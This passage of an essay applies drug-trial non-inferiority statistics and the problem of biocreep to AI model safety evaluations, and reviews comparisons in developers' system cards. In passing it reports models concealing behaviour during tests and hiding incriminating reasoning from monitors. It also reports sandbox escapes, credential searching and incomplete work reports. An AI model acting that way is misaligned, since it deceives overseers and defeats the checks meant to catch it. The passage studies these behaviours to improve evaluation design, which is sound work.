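The evaluator therefore also needs controls that are only slightly worse than the old model. A simple way to make one is to let the model without safeguards answer a small, random share of the old model's requests. The table shows how many of 1,000 requests the model without safeguards would have to answer.

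| Requests answered without safeguards | Overall failure rate | True increase, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 27 | 7% | 2 |
| 53 | 9% | 4 |
| 107 | 13% | 8 |

If the measured increases are consistently a quarter too small, the evaluator has measured the dilution and can correct for it. With only 27 substituted requests, chance can easily distort the measured increase, so the evaluator has to repeat the exercise or use more requests. Retraining the old model to be slightly worse gives a more realistic control, because the retrained model's failures may be as subtle as those of a real successor.

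The first row compares the old model with itself. The true difference is zero, so about 95% of the 95% intervals should include zero. If fewer do, the evaluator has underestimated the noise or treated the two sets of responses differently. But a test that detects nothing would also show no difference here, so this comparison cannot replace the dangerous controls.

The sample sizes for the main test are also large enough for these controls. A test large enough to give an equally safe model a 90% chance of passing also has about a 90% chance of showing that a model worse by exactly the margin is significantly worse than the old one. The evaluator can state in the plan that a pass will count only if the evaluation finds this control significantly worse than the old model. The European Medicines Agency likewise wants companies to specify in the protocol how they will assess assay sensitivity.

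### Kaplan's calibrated instrument

Kaplan tried most of these checks on Qwen3.5-9B and on a second small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, which does not reason before it answers. Kaplan trained copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100% across copies. Every copy received the same amount of training.

The copies then answered questions on other subjects. Thirty questions about seeking unneeded resources measured what Kaplan calls self-interest. Another 30 tested whether the copies would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 were harmful requests from an existing benchmark.

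Each version answered every question twice, so Kaplan could compare its two sets of answers. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero for 1 of 40 on accepting oversight and for none on harmful requests.

The table shows how far the share of acceptable answers on self-interest fell, compared with a copy that had received only correct medical advice.

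| Share of harmful training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points | Not tested |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 | 18.6 |
| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 | 26.5 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 | 30.6 |

With reasoning on, the upper limit for the comparison at 75% was 3.2 points, so the model would have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5. With reasoning off, the same model was 30 points worse. The method could detect a drop with reasoning on, since it found one of 12 points at 100%. But a short stretch of reasoning hid most of the change in the less harmfully trained model. In a separate experiment at 75%, reasoning for about 256 tokens (short pieces of text) reduced the drop from 21 points to 5.

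A ceiling effect explains part of this. With reasoning on, Qwen gave acceptable answers about 95% of the time, and another grader, which scored answers from 1 to 7, gave 97% of the comparison copy's answers the top score. Kaplan points out that a ceiling can't explain the whole 30-point gap.

On self-interest questions, the smallest drop that the evaluation could detect 80% of the time was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. On harmful requests it was between 11 and 23 points, too large to support a margin of 2 points. Combining the subjects into one score would have hidden a large drop in one of them. In a preliminary run, fully harmful training lowered a combined score for seven kinds of behaviour by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the self-interest score alone worsened by about 18 points.

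Even training on correct advice changed the models. It reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off. Kaplan therefore used the copy trained on correct advice as the comparator, which isolates the effect of the harmful answers. A developer deciding whether to release a new model should compare it with the old one, since users will experience every effect of the new training.

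Kaplan also measured how far the models' internal activity had moved in directions associated with traits such as power-seeking. In Qwen, the power-seeking measure had made 71% of its full shift when the training data was 75% harmful, even though the model's answers with reasoning on had barely changed. But training on correct medical advice had already moved this measure about twice as far as the harmful content then did. A change in an internal measure can therefore show that a model has changed without showing that it has become more dangerous.

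The study covers two small models and mostly one training run for each share of harmful answers. Kaplan made the changes deliberately, and an ordinary update may change a larger model differently. The results still show that an evaluation can detect a known danger in one setting and miss most of it in another, so evaluators need positive controls in every setting that customers will use.

### Dangers unlike the control

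A positive control shows only that the evaluation can detect the kind of danger the control poses. In the saxagliptin trial, a third group taking a drug known to cause heart attacks could have shown that the researchers would notice extra heart attacks, but not that they would notice extra heart failure. Likewise, catching a model that openly answers requests about weapons is little evidence that the evaluation would catch an agent that quietly copies customers' passwords.

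A model that deliberately conceals dangerous behavior would be the hardest to detect. Graders gave Kaplan's questions about 6 out of 7 for resemblance to a test, so such a model could probably have recognized them. Kaplan found no sign that this resemblance affected the results, because changes were no smaller on the self-interest questions that looked more like a test. But the models had learned bad habits from medical advice, and nobody had trained them to behave well only during tests.

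Evaluators can build a control for concealment too. Kaplan cites researchers who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They could adjust the model's internal activity to make it behave during a test as it did with real users. An evaluation that misses a planted deception like this can't rule out a real one. Even an evaluation that detects it may miss a new model that conceals its behaviour in a way the researchers did not think to plant.

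## What happens when each model is compared only with the one before it?

A non-inferiority test limits how much worse a new model may be than the model it replaces. Once released, the new model becomes the baseline for the next comparison, so the next model may be a little worse again. With a margin of 2 percentage points, a failure rate could rise from 5% to almost 25% over ten releases, even though every model passed its test. With a ratio margin of 1.3, ten releases could multiply the failure rate by up to 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8, taking it from 0.1% to almost 1.4%.

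Medical statisticians call this gradual deterioration biocreep, and *Through the looking glass* gives "technocreep" as the equivalent for medical devices. It can happen because non-inferiority, unlike superiority, is not transitive. If model B is safer than A and C is safer than B, then C is safer than A. But if B fails 1.5 points more often than A, and C fails 1.5 points more often than B, then C fails 3 points more often than A, even though each new model is within 2 points of its predecessor.

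### Small losses add up faster than large ones

A developer is very unlikely to reach 25% in ten steps of 2 points each. A model that is worse by the full 2-point margin passes the test only 2.5% of the time, so the chance that ten such models pass in a row is about 1 in 10 quadrillion. Models that are worse by a smaller amount are much more likely to pass.

The table uses the paired test planned earlier, with 1,450 requests, a margin of 2 points and models that disagree on 5.5% of requests. The developer proposes ten candidates in turn, each worse than the model then in use by the same amount, and the evaluator draws new requests for each test.

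| True worsening of each candidate, in points | Chance that a candidate passes | Average rise in the failure rate after ten candidates, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 68% | 3.4 |
| 0.75 | 53% | 4.0 |
| 1 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 1.5 | 13% | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 0.5 |

Candidates that are 0.75 points worse do about eight times as much damage on average as candidates that are 2 points worse, because they pass the test about 20 times as often.

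The table assumes that every candidate is worse than the model before it. If candidates were as likely to be safer as more dangerous, the test would reject more of the dangerous ones and the failure rate would tend to fall. Creep therefore requires something that keeps making new candidates more dangerous. Customers' complaints about unnecessary refusals could have this effect if the developer responded by making each new model slightly more willing to comply.

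Adding up the published differences would understate the rise in the failure rate, because a worse model tends to pass when chance has made it look better than it is. In this test, models that are truly 1 point worse and still pass appear only 0.37 points worse on average. After five such releases, the published differences would add up to less than 2 points on average, while the true failure rate would have risen by 5 points.

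Errors that make two models look more alike than they are speed up the creep. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* warns that if 10% of the participants in a drug trial switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly passing the new drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The grader in the earlier example, which makes every difference look a quarter smaller, would have a similar effect. A model that is 1 point worse would appear 0.75 points worse and pass 53% of the time instead of 37%. If the developer keeps the same grader, the error recurs at every release.

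### Repeated attempts and reused requests

A developer whose candidate fails can retrain it with small changes and try again. Suppose each version is 1 point worse than the old model and the evaluator tests each on new requests. Each version then has a 37% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of three passes is 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. If each version is worse by the full margin, three attempts raise the chance of at least one pass from 2.5% to about 7%.

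The evaluator can restore the 2.5% limit by dividing it among the attempts, so each of three attempts gets an error rate of about 0.83%. An equally safe model then has an 80% chance of passing at the first attempt, down from 90%. A model that is 1 point worse still has about a 53% chance of passing at least once. The correction also fails if the developer tests many candidates privately and submits only the one that did best, because the evaluator can't divide the error rate among unreported attempts.

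Reusing the same requests can also make a new model look safer than it is. Suppose the developer takes the 30 requests in the running example that only the new model failed and trains it to refuse 20 of them, without changing its behaviour on any other request. On the original 1,000 requests, the new model now fails 35 times and the old model 50, and the upper limit for the difference is about −0.3 points. The new model appears significantly safer, but it is as dangerous as before on requests from real users.

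A developer can cause the same problem without training on the test requests, by running the test after every small change and keeping the changes that lower the score. Some of the improvement will be real, but some will come from quirks of those particular requests. An evaluator can prevent this by drawing new requests for each release or by withholding the requests and detailed results from the developer.

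### Evidence of creep in medicine

Medicine has had chains of non-inferiority trials for decades, but the evidence that they have made treatments worse is mixed. Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, blames lenient margins. In antibiotic trials with a margin of 15 percentage points and 300 patients, a new drug could pass even if its observed cure rate was 5.9 points lower than the existing drug's. If the existing drug cured 80% of patients, a new one that truly cured 70% would leave 50% more patients uncured but still have an 18% chance of passing. Fleming thought that two or three generations of such trials could bring ineffective drugs to market.

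Fleming's main example is a series of drugs given to patients with a fever and too few white blood cells, in case they have a fungal infection. The first drug, amphotericin B deoxycholate, won approval based on trials that had fewer than 100 patients and did not reliably show a benefit. A later trial compared it with a second drug, liposomal amphotericin B, and each succeeded in 49% of patients. A third drug, voriconazole, then succeeded in 23.7% of patients against 30.1% for the second, with an interval for the difference from −12 to −0.1 percentage points. Voriconazole would have passed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 15 points. In 2001 an FDA advisory committee judged the evidence inadequate, so regulators had a chance to stop the creep in this case.

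The series also shows that a change of endpoint can invalidate comparisons across the chain. The second drug's success rate was 49% in one trial and 30.1% in the next, largely because the researchers changed the definition of a persistent fever. The third drug's 23.7% cannot be compared directly with the first drug's 49%, because the two rates measure different outcomes.

Generations of non-inferiority trials also led the FDA to approve more than a dozen antibiotics each for ear infections, sinus infections and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. Fleming doubts that these drugs help patients, but this doesn't show that each was worse than the last. The early drugs may have done little good for these conditions, and later ones may have matched them.

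In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated series of drug trials to find out when creep occurs. Each series began with a trial of an effective drug against placebo, in which patients on placebo had events such as deaths at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, each with 500 patients per group. To pass, a new drug had to keep at least half of the estimated effect of the drug it was compared with. They called a drug ineffective if the placebo event rate was at most 1.1 times the rate on the drug, and harmful if patients did worse on it than on placebo.

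When the constancy assumption held, so that each drug worked equally well in every trial, creep was rare. In most of the settings they tried, fewer than 1% of the series led to the approval of an ineffective drug. They then broke the assumption by supposing that the drugs worked only in some patients, whose share changed from trial to trial. The table gives the results for one of the least favourable settings, in which the new drugs were on average much weaker than the first. Each trial ended after 100 or 500 events.

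| Share of patients in whom the drugs work | Series that approved an ineffective drug, 100 events | Same, 500 events | Series that approved a harmful drug, 100 events | Same, 500 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Varies at random | 13.3% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Falls from 95% to 45% over the series | 16.3% | 10.2% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Larger trials almost eliminated creep when the constancy assumption held, but not when the share of suitable patients kept falling. A larger trial reduces chance error, but it doesn't correct a mistaken belief about how well the comparator works.

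Two other changes made the results much worse. When the simulated researchers ignored the uncertainty in the comparator's estimated effect, an ineffective drug was approved in up to 48% of series and a harmful one in up to 36%. In another simulation, the share of suitable patients fell as before, but new drugs were on average slightly weaker than the current comparator instead of varying around a fixed level. The share of series in which an ineffective drug was approved rose from zero to 23%, even with the correct statistics. This second simulation is the most like AI development, because developers often build a new model from the old one or with a similar method, so a weakness can carry over and grow.

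The first trial also mattered because every later estimate started from its estimate of the first drug's effect. In one setting, the few series that ended with the approval of an ineffective drug were usually ones where the first drug's effect had been overestimated by more than in the other series.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson generally used the approved drug with the best estimated effect as the comparator. In the simulations where the constancy assumption held, they also tried picking the drug that gave an ineffective new drug the best chance of passing, and the rates of creep were similar. They did not simulate always using the latest approved drug, which would correspond to an AI developer comparing each candidate with its latest release. They also counted creep only when an approved drug was worse than placebo or only slightly better, so a series of drugs could lose about three-quarters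 of the first drug's effect without being counted. *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) defines creep more broadly, as the approval of therapies that provide meaningfully less benefit. That definition fits AI models better, since a model can become much more dangerous and still be safer than one with no safeguards.

*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) examines whether the margins used in actual trials are strict enough to keep out worse treatments. Gladstone and Vach collected 174 non-inferiority trials from registers and four major medical journals. For each trial, they estimated the probability that a treatment that passed was less effective than the existing one. They did this by simulating the trial 10,000 times with its actual margin and sample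 size, drawing the new treatment's true effect from an assumed distribution.

| Assumed share of new treatments that are worse | Average share of passing treatments that are worse |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

The trials therefore filtered out some of the worse treatments but let many through. Gladstone and Vach focus on the middle row, where the median probability across trials was 56%. They conclude that most trials do not protect sufficiently against a decline. This conclusion depends on 69% of new treatments being worse, which they assumed and did not measure. In the first row, treatments would improve on average.

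In the published comparisons that Aberegg and colleagues sorted, 28 significant results favoured the new treatment and 22 went against it, which suggests a less pessimistic starting point. But researchers may be less likely to publish unfavourable results, and small losses often don't reach significance. Neither review followed a chain of treatments over time, so neither can show directly how often creep occurs.

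### Updates to medical software

Software makes creep easier because a company can release an update in weeks, while a new drug takes years. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting makers of medical machine-learning software describe their planned changes in advance, together with a procedure for checking them. Once the agency approved the procedure, the company could release updates without further review. The proposal did not specify what the procedure should be.

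Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) designed and compared several policies for approving changes to medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. One of their examples is ContaCT, which searches brain scans for blocked arteries and alerts a specialist. It had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. Its maker might later train it on more scans or add information from patients' records, and either change could make it better or worse.

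Under one definition, an update is acceptable if it is non-inferior on every endpoint and superior on at least one. This is stricter than an ordinary non-inferiority test, but a series of acceptable updates can still produce a model that is not acceptable compared with the original. In one simulation, the endpoints were sensitivity and specificity, and the margin was 5 points. Each update lowered one endpoint by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one it lowered. Every update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but after two updates both endpoints were 1.25 points lower than at the start.

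The company proposed a new version at each of 200 time points. When the simulated regulator compared each version only with the last approved one, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity from 0.787 to 0.719. The software would have missed about 28% of true cases instead of 21%. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 time points, then alternately declined and improved for ten time points at a time. The table shows how the final versions performed under each policy.

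| Each new version must pass against | Steady decline: sensitivity, specificity | Improvement, then ups and downs: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0.788, 0.787 | 0.697, 0.697 |
| The last approved version | 0.715, 0.719 | 0.801, 0.801 |
| The original version | 0.779, 0.778 | 0.749, 0.749 |
| All approved versions, with a fixed error budget | 0.778, 0.781 | 0.799, 0.799 |
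| All approved versions, with a budget that grows after improvements | 0.777, 0.782 | 0.799, 0.799 |

Comparing each version with the original prevented the steady decline, but did badly once the software had improved, because later versions could lose most of the improvement and still pass. Similarly, if an AI developer had cut its failure rate from 10% to 2%, a test against the original model with a margin of 2 points could allow the rate to climb back to almost 12%. Comparing with the last approved version worked slightly better than any other policy in the second simulation, so it doesn't always cause creep. Only the policies that used all the approved versions did well in both simulations.

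### How the error budget works

The policy with a fixed error budget, which Feng, Emerson and Simon call aACP-BAC, counts an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier. This definition includes biocreep, because a version can be acceptable next to its predecessor and still be a bad approval next to the original. The regulator proceeds as follows:

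1. When the company proposes a version, the regulator assigns it an error rate and a maximum waiting time.
2. As new patient data arrive, the regulator tests the version at planned intervals, with stricter boundaries to allow for the repeated looks.
3. At each look, the regulator compares it with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first comparison it fails. If another version wins approval in the meantime, the regulator adds that version to the list.
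4. The regulator approves the candidate only if it passes every comparison before its waiting time runs out.
5. The error rates assigned to all candidates in a moving window, such as the last 15 time points, must add up to no more than a fixed total. When a test leaves the window, the regulator can spend its share again.

A candidate must pass every comparison, so the regulator does not have to divide the candidate's error rate among them, just as with separate tests for each area of harm. But each new candidate is another chance for a mistake, so the regulator must divide the total allowed error rate among candidates.

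If the proof's assumptions hold, the expected number of bad approvals in any window is no higher than the budget. The simulations used a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 time points, so the chance of at least one bad approval in a window was at most 20%. That is much looser than the 2.5% limit a single test usually places on the chance of approving one bad candidate. If the regulator divided the 0.2 equally among 15 candidates, each candidate's test would have an error rate of about 1.3%. In the running example with 1,450 pairs, this would lower an equally safe model's chance of passing from 90% to about 85%, before counting the other comparisons it must pass.

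The window has to be finite, because otherwise the regulator would never recover any of the budget, and the error rate available for each new candidate would shrink until almost no update could pass. But bad approvals can still accumulate over many years with a finite window. Feng, Emerson and Simon conclude that no policy of this kind can control errors indefinitely without large sacrifices in performance. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

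Their other policy, aACP-BABR, is for regulators who would tolerate an occasional loss if the software improves on average. It gives the company more of the error budget when an approved version proves superior to the current benchmark and replaces it. The regulator limits the ratio of the expected number of bad approvals to one plus the expected number of new benchmarks, and sets a similar limit on falsely declared benchmarks. If the ratio counted all approvals instead of new benchmarks, a company could enlarge its error budget by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other.

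Both error-budget policies protect against creep but delay improvements, so patients would have worse software for longer. In another simulation, the company retrained its software as data accumulated. All the policies that allowed updates ended with a specificity of about 0.95 or 0.96, but the average over the whole period was 0.928 if the regulator approved every update without testing, 0.879 if it compared each update only with the last approved version, and 0.858 under either error-budget policy. When each proposed version was 4 points better than the one in use, the averages were 0.790 without testing, 0.770 with comparison only to the last approved version, and 0.753 and 0.757 under the two error-budget policies.

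The guarantees also depend on stable conditions. In simulations where each version's performance rose and fell over time, the error-budget policy still controlled bad approvals if new versions stayed worse than the approved one throughout. When the ranking of versions kept changing, the regulator approved versions that had looked better for a while, and sensitivity ended at 0.633, compared with 0.773 if the original version had been kept. Feng, Emerson and Simon recommend checking that rankings are reasonably constant before using either policy.

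These results come from 50 repetitions of each simulation, and the researchers designed the steady decline to provoke creep. The results show that a sequence of acceptable updates can do damage, but not how often companies produce such a sequence. A peer-reviewed version, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) in *Biometrics*, reaches the same main conclusion. The FDA describes a later research project to design a method for approving modifications while reusing one central benchmark dataset, because assembling a new dataset may be impractical when changes are minor or frequent.

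### Applying these policies to general-purpose models

In the running example, suppose a developer proposes four models in a row, each with a failure rate 0.5 percentage points higher than the last, so that the rate would rise from 5% to 7%. If the evaluator compares each model only with its predecessor, all four pass about 22% of the time. If each must also pass against the original, with new requests at each release and 5.5% disagreement in every comparison, the chance that all four pass is below 0.1%.

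Running the earlier models again takes far less testing than tightening the margin. To limit the total increase over ten releases to 2 points, the evaluator could set a margin of 0.2 points for each release, but a test with 90% power would then need about 145,000 pairs instead of 1,450.

However, an evaluator can do this only while those models remain available. When a developer retires a model, outside evaluators who used it through the developer's servers lose access. The developer would have to archive each model with its filters, system prompt and scaffold, since the earlier tests applied to the whole system. If it kept only the scores, a comparison with the original would depend on the constancy assumption, and failures of that assumption caused most of the creep in Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations. A developer that can't keep every version could keep the original and the safest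 version so far.

*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine prevention, recommends basing non-inferiority margins at least partly on the comparator drug's original trials against placebo, rather than only on its result in a later comparison. Drug researchers then have to trust that the old results still apply, whereas an AI developer that has archived the reference model can test it again.

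Fresh, representative data may be harder to obtain. Feng, Emerson and Simon assume that the regulator receives new data representative of current patients at every time point. They acknowledge that the true diagnosis may be unavailable for some tests, partly because a test result changes what doctors and patients do next. With a chat assistant, the requests may depend on which model is in use, because users who notice that the new model is more helpful with fraud may ask for such help more often. The evaluator can give both models the same new requests, but must decide whether to collect them from users of the old model, users of the new one, or both.

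The endpoints are also less stable than sensitivity and specificity. Evaluators replace tests that have become too easy and add new ones as attackers change their methods. Each time, they must run the archived models on the new test, or the chain of comparisons breaks, as it did when researchers redefined a persistent fever. If the new test requires expert attackers to spend time on every model, comparing a candidate with ten earlier versions could cost several times as much as comparing it with one.

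Some new endpoints have no useful comparator. If a new model can carry out a cyberattack that none of its predecessors could complete, the old models' failure rate is zero because they were incapable, not because they had good safeguards. An evaluator can still measure the difference between the two rates, but not their ratio, because the old rate is zero. With a margin of 2 percentage points, the first capable model could help with almost 2% of such requests and still pass. The developer needs to set an absolute limit for that harm before releasing the model, because the model will then become the comparator for the next one.

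## Do developers' published comparisons meet the standard?

Developers often compare a new model with older ones in its system card, and they sometimes claim something close to "no riskier". To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know whether the developer set a margin beforehand, reran the old model and included a positive control, as well as how many cases it used, how wide the intervals were and which earlier models it included. These details may also matter to regulators, because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a category of "similarly safe or safer" models.

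### GPT-5.5 and its predecessor

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) concludes that GPT-5.5 performs "on par with" GPT-5.4 at avoiding disallowed content, and that the regressions in most categories are not statistically significant. OpenAI tested the models on difficult conversations modelled on real use and published the share of responses that were not unsafe. The table converts those scores into failure rates.

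| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Change from GPT-5.4, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | +7.5 |
| Hate | 19.2% | 7.3% | 5.7% | 13.2% | +7.5 |
| Self-harm | 7.4% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 4.1% | +2.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.4% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% | +2.5 |
| Other sexual content | 6.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 7.5% | +0.8 |
| Non-violent crime | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% | +0.7 |
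| Violent crime | 4.5% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.1% | −0.8 |
| Violence | 20.0% | 12.3% | 16.9% | 15.4% | −1.5 |
| Harassment | 29.4% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 17.8% | −3.2 |

GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 in six categories and better in three. The average failure rate, weighting each category equally, rose from 6.4% to 8.2%. OpenAI does not give a non-inferiority margin, confidence intervals or the number of conversations for these results. Its claim about the regressions covers only "most" of them, and it does not name the exceptions.

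Even without the sample sizes, a reader can tell that GPT-5.5 would fail in the first four categories under the running example's margin of 2 percentage points. The observed increase in each is above 2 points, and the upper limit of an interval cannot lie below the observed difference. That margin may be too strict for such a difficult test, though. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. If one in a thousand real conversations is like these, an increase of 7.5 points among them adds less than 0.01 points overall.

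The extremism results show why the missing sample sizes matter. Three consecutive models had no failures, and then GPT-5.5 failed 7.5% of the time. Suppose OpenAI used 40 conversations per model, the smallest number that can produce exactly 7.5% if each conversation either passes or fails. The table gives score intervals for that sample size and two larger ones, treating the samples as independent.

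| Hypothetical conversations per model | Failures, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Ordinary significance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 and 3 | −2.5 to +19.9 | Not significant |
| 80 | 0 and 6 | +1.4 to +15.4 | Significantly worse |
| 1,000 | 0 and 75 | +6.0 to +9.3 | Significantly worse |

With 40 conversations, the data would be compatible with anything from 2.5 points better to about 20 points worse. The difference would not be statistically significant, but that would be due more to the small size of the test than to how GPT-5.5 behaves.

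The older models in the table add some evidence. Suppose again that there were 40 conversations and that each of the three failures came from a conversation that the other models handled safely. If all four models were equally safe, the chance that the newest one would account for all three failures is (1/4)³, or about 1.6%, compared with (1/2)³, or 12.5%, if GPT-5.4 were the only comparator. But extremism stands out only because it is one of the worst results among nine categories, so the 1.6% overstates the evidence. The extra columns also let readers look for creep. On other sexual content, the failure rate rose from 6.0% to 6.7% and then 7.5%, less than a percentage point at each step. However, GPT-5.1 had also failed 6.7% of the time, and the changes may be noise.

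OpenAI took the older models' scores from their latest versions rather than reusing the figures it published at launch. This suits a claim about whether users will be worse off after switching to the new model. It is less useful for measuring long-term drift, because if OpenAI has updated GPT-5.2 since its release, the comparison leaves out the original version.

The choice of conversations may favour the new model. OpenAI avoided the problem of easy cases by building the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. In the paired version of the running example, the old model failed on 50 requests and the new one failed on 25 of those. On a benchmark of only those 50 requests, the old model would fail on all of them and the new one on half, even though the new model fails more often overall. If OpenAI selected conversations this way using GPT-5.4's failures, GPT-5.5 had an advantage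 and still did worse in six categories.

OpenAI traced the increase on hate to requests to translate text with disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations. It left the original score in the table with an explanatory note. But GPT-5.4 may have answered similar requests, in which case its score needs the same correction. If a developer checks for grading errors only when results are bad, it will mostly find errors that count against the new model.

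For one test of biochemistry knowledge, OpenAI did set a threshold in advance, deciding that a 30% increase over GPT-5.4's score would call for further investigation. The score rose from 30.97% to 32.32%, which OpenAI describes as well within the threshold. This threshold resembles a margin, but OpenAI compared it with the observed difference instead of an upper confidence limit, and it does not explain why it chose 30%. How close GPT-5.5 Pro, the same underlying model with more computation, came to the threshold depends on whether 30% means percentage points or a relative increase. It scored 39.26%, which is 8.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 and far below a 30-point threshold, but the relative increase is 27%, only just below 30%.

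### A better comparison in the same card

OpenAI made a stronger comparison of how the two models behave as coding agents inside the company. It cut off recordings of real work at fixed points and had both models continue from there, so the comparison was paired. A monitoring model then rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, with statistically significant increases in some specific behaviours, such as ignoring a user's limits on what code to change.

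Nearly all of this behaviour was low severity. The rate at level 3 was 0.01% for both models, and neither reached level 4. But OpenAI would need about 437,000 samples from each model to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling of the level 3 rate.

OpenAI also checked whether the monitor could recognize known misbehaviour, which is part of what a positive control should establish. It ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that people had rated at level 3, and the monitor rated them at level 3 or higher 97.6% of the time. To imitate an unfamiliar problem, OpenAI then removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the level-3 cases at level 2 or higher, but fewer than half at level 3. If a new model misbehaved in an unfamiliar way, the measured increase at level 3 could therefore be less than half the real one. OpenAI says that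 people mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4, and that it is developing ways to bring unusual lower-rated cases to their attention.

The card also describes a check that comes close to testing the old model against itself. OpenAI generated new GPT-5.4 answers to real ChatGPT conversations and compared them with the answers GPT-5.4 originally gave. The unsafe rates differed, so OpenAI calls the method experimental and warns that its biases are sometimes significant. Publishing this check is good practice because it shows readers that the method may find a difference where there is none.

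### Newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims that Astra performed on par with or better than GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. It gives 95% intervals for a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. It also warns readers not to compare the results with scores in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. Such a comparison would depend on the constancy assumption from drug trials, and OpenAI is right not to rely on it.

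But intervals do not correct for a test that favours one model. OpenAI had attacker models write the jailbreaks against past GPT models, and says the older models' lower refusal rates are therefore to be expected. The test can show whether Astra's resistance extends beyond its training examples, because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, but it can't show how Astra and Sol would compare if attackers put equal effort into each. A second test comes closer to that comparison, because its attackers adjust their approach to the model's answers over several turns. OpenAI reports that Astra improved on that test too.

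The most informative comparison uses simulated coding work. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's monitor raised 34 flags at level 3 or above for Astra across 54,218 tasks, and 73 for Sol. If Sol did the same number of tasks and the flags were independent, Astra's flag rate was 0.47 times Sol's, with a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.70. Astra would then pass both a non-inferiority test and a superiority test.

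But OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitor reads. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. There is no evidence that the monitor's performance fell that far, but because monitorability is known to have declined, OpenAI needs to measure the monitor's accuracy on each model separately. Socket also notes that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, an increase that the total hides.

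OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. As thezvi quotes it, OpenAI found regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries in response. It also disclosed that the models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. These findings are evidence that the tests can detect some kinds of worsening. After an adjustment like this, an evaluator should test the model with new attacks.

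Anthropic has published a comparison with an unusually good set of older models. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Most tasks could not be solved without escaping it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The two older models serve as positive controls because their high rates show that the test can detect this behavior.

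The comparison also included Opus 5.5, which did so in 3.3% of scenarios and was therefore a much stricter comparator than Mythos 5.1. If each model faced 1,800 independent scenarios once, the interval for the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 runs from about −1.3 to +0.9 percentage points. Mythos 5.2 would then pass against the safest older model in the group at a margin of 2 points or even 1. The main doubt is evaluation awareness. Anthropic says it has risen and makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, and Google has also reported it for Gemini 4 Argon.

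Anthropic also claims that the safeguards on Fable 5.2, the version for general use, are just as robust as those on Fable 5.1, and this claim needs a non-inferiority test more than the others. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. That benefits users if the extra requests it allows are harmless, but blocks would also fall if the filters let more dangerous requests through, so the drop can't support the claim. Anthropic would have to send the same harmful requests through both versions of the safeguards and show that the new version misses at most a stated number more than the old one.

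Anthropic's wording is sometimes more cautious. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the results of the company's standard safety evaluations as "mixed" compared with Mythos 5. That is less reassuring than "on par", but readers know to look for the categories that got worse.

### Safety cases that rely on "no worse"

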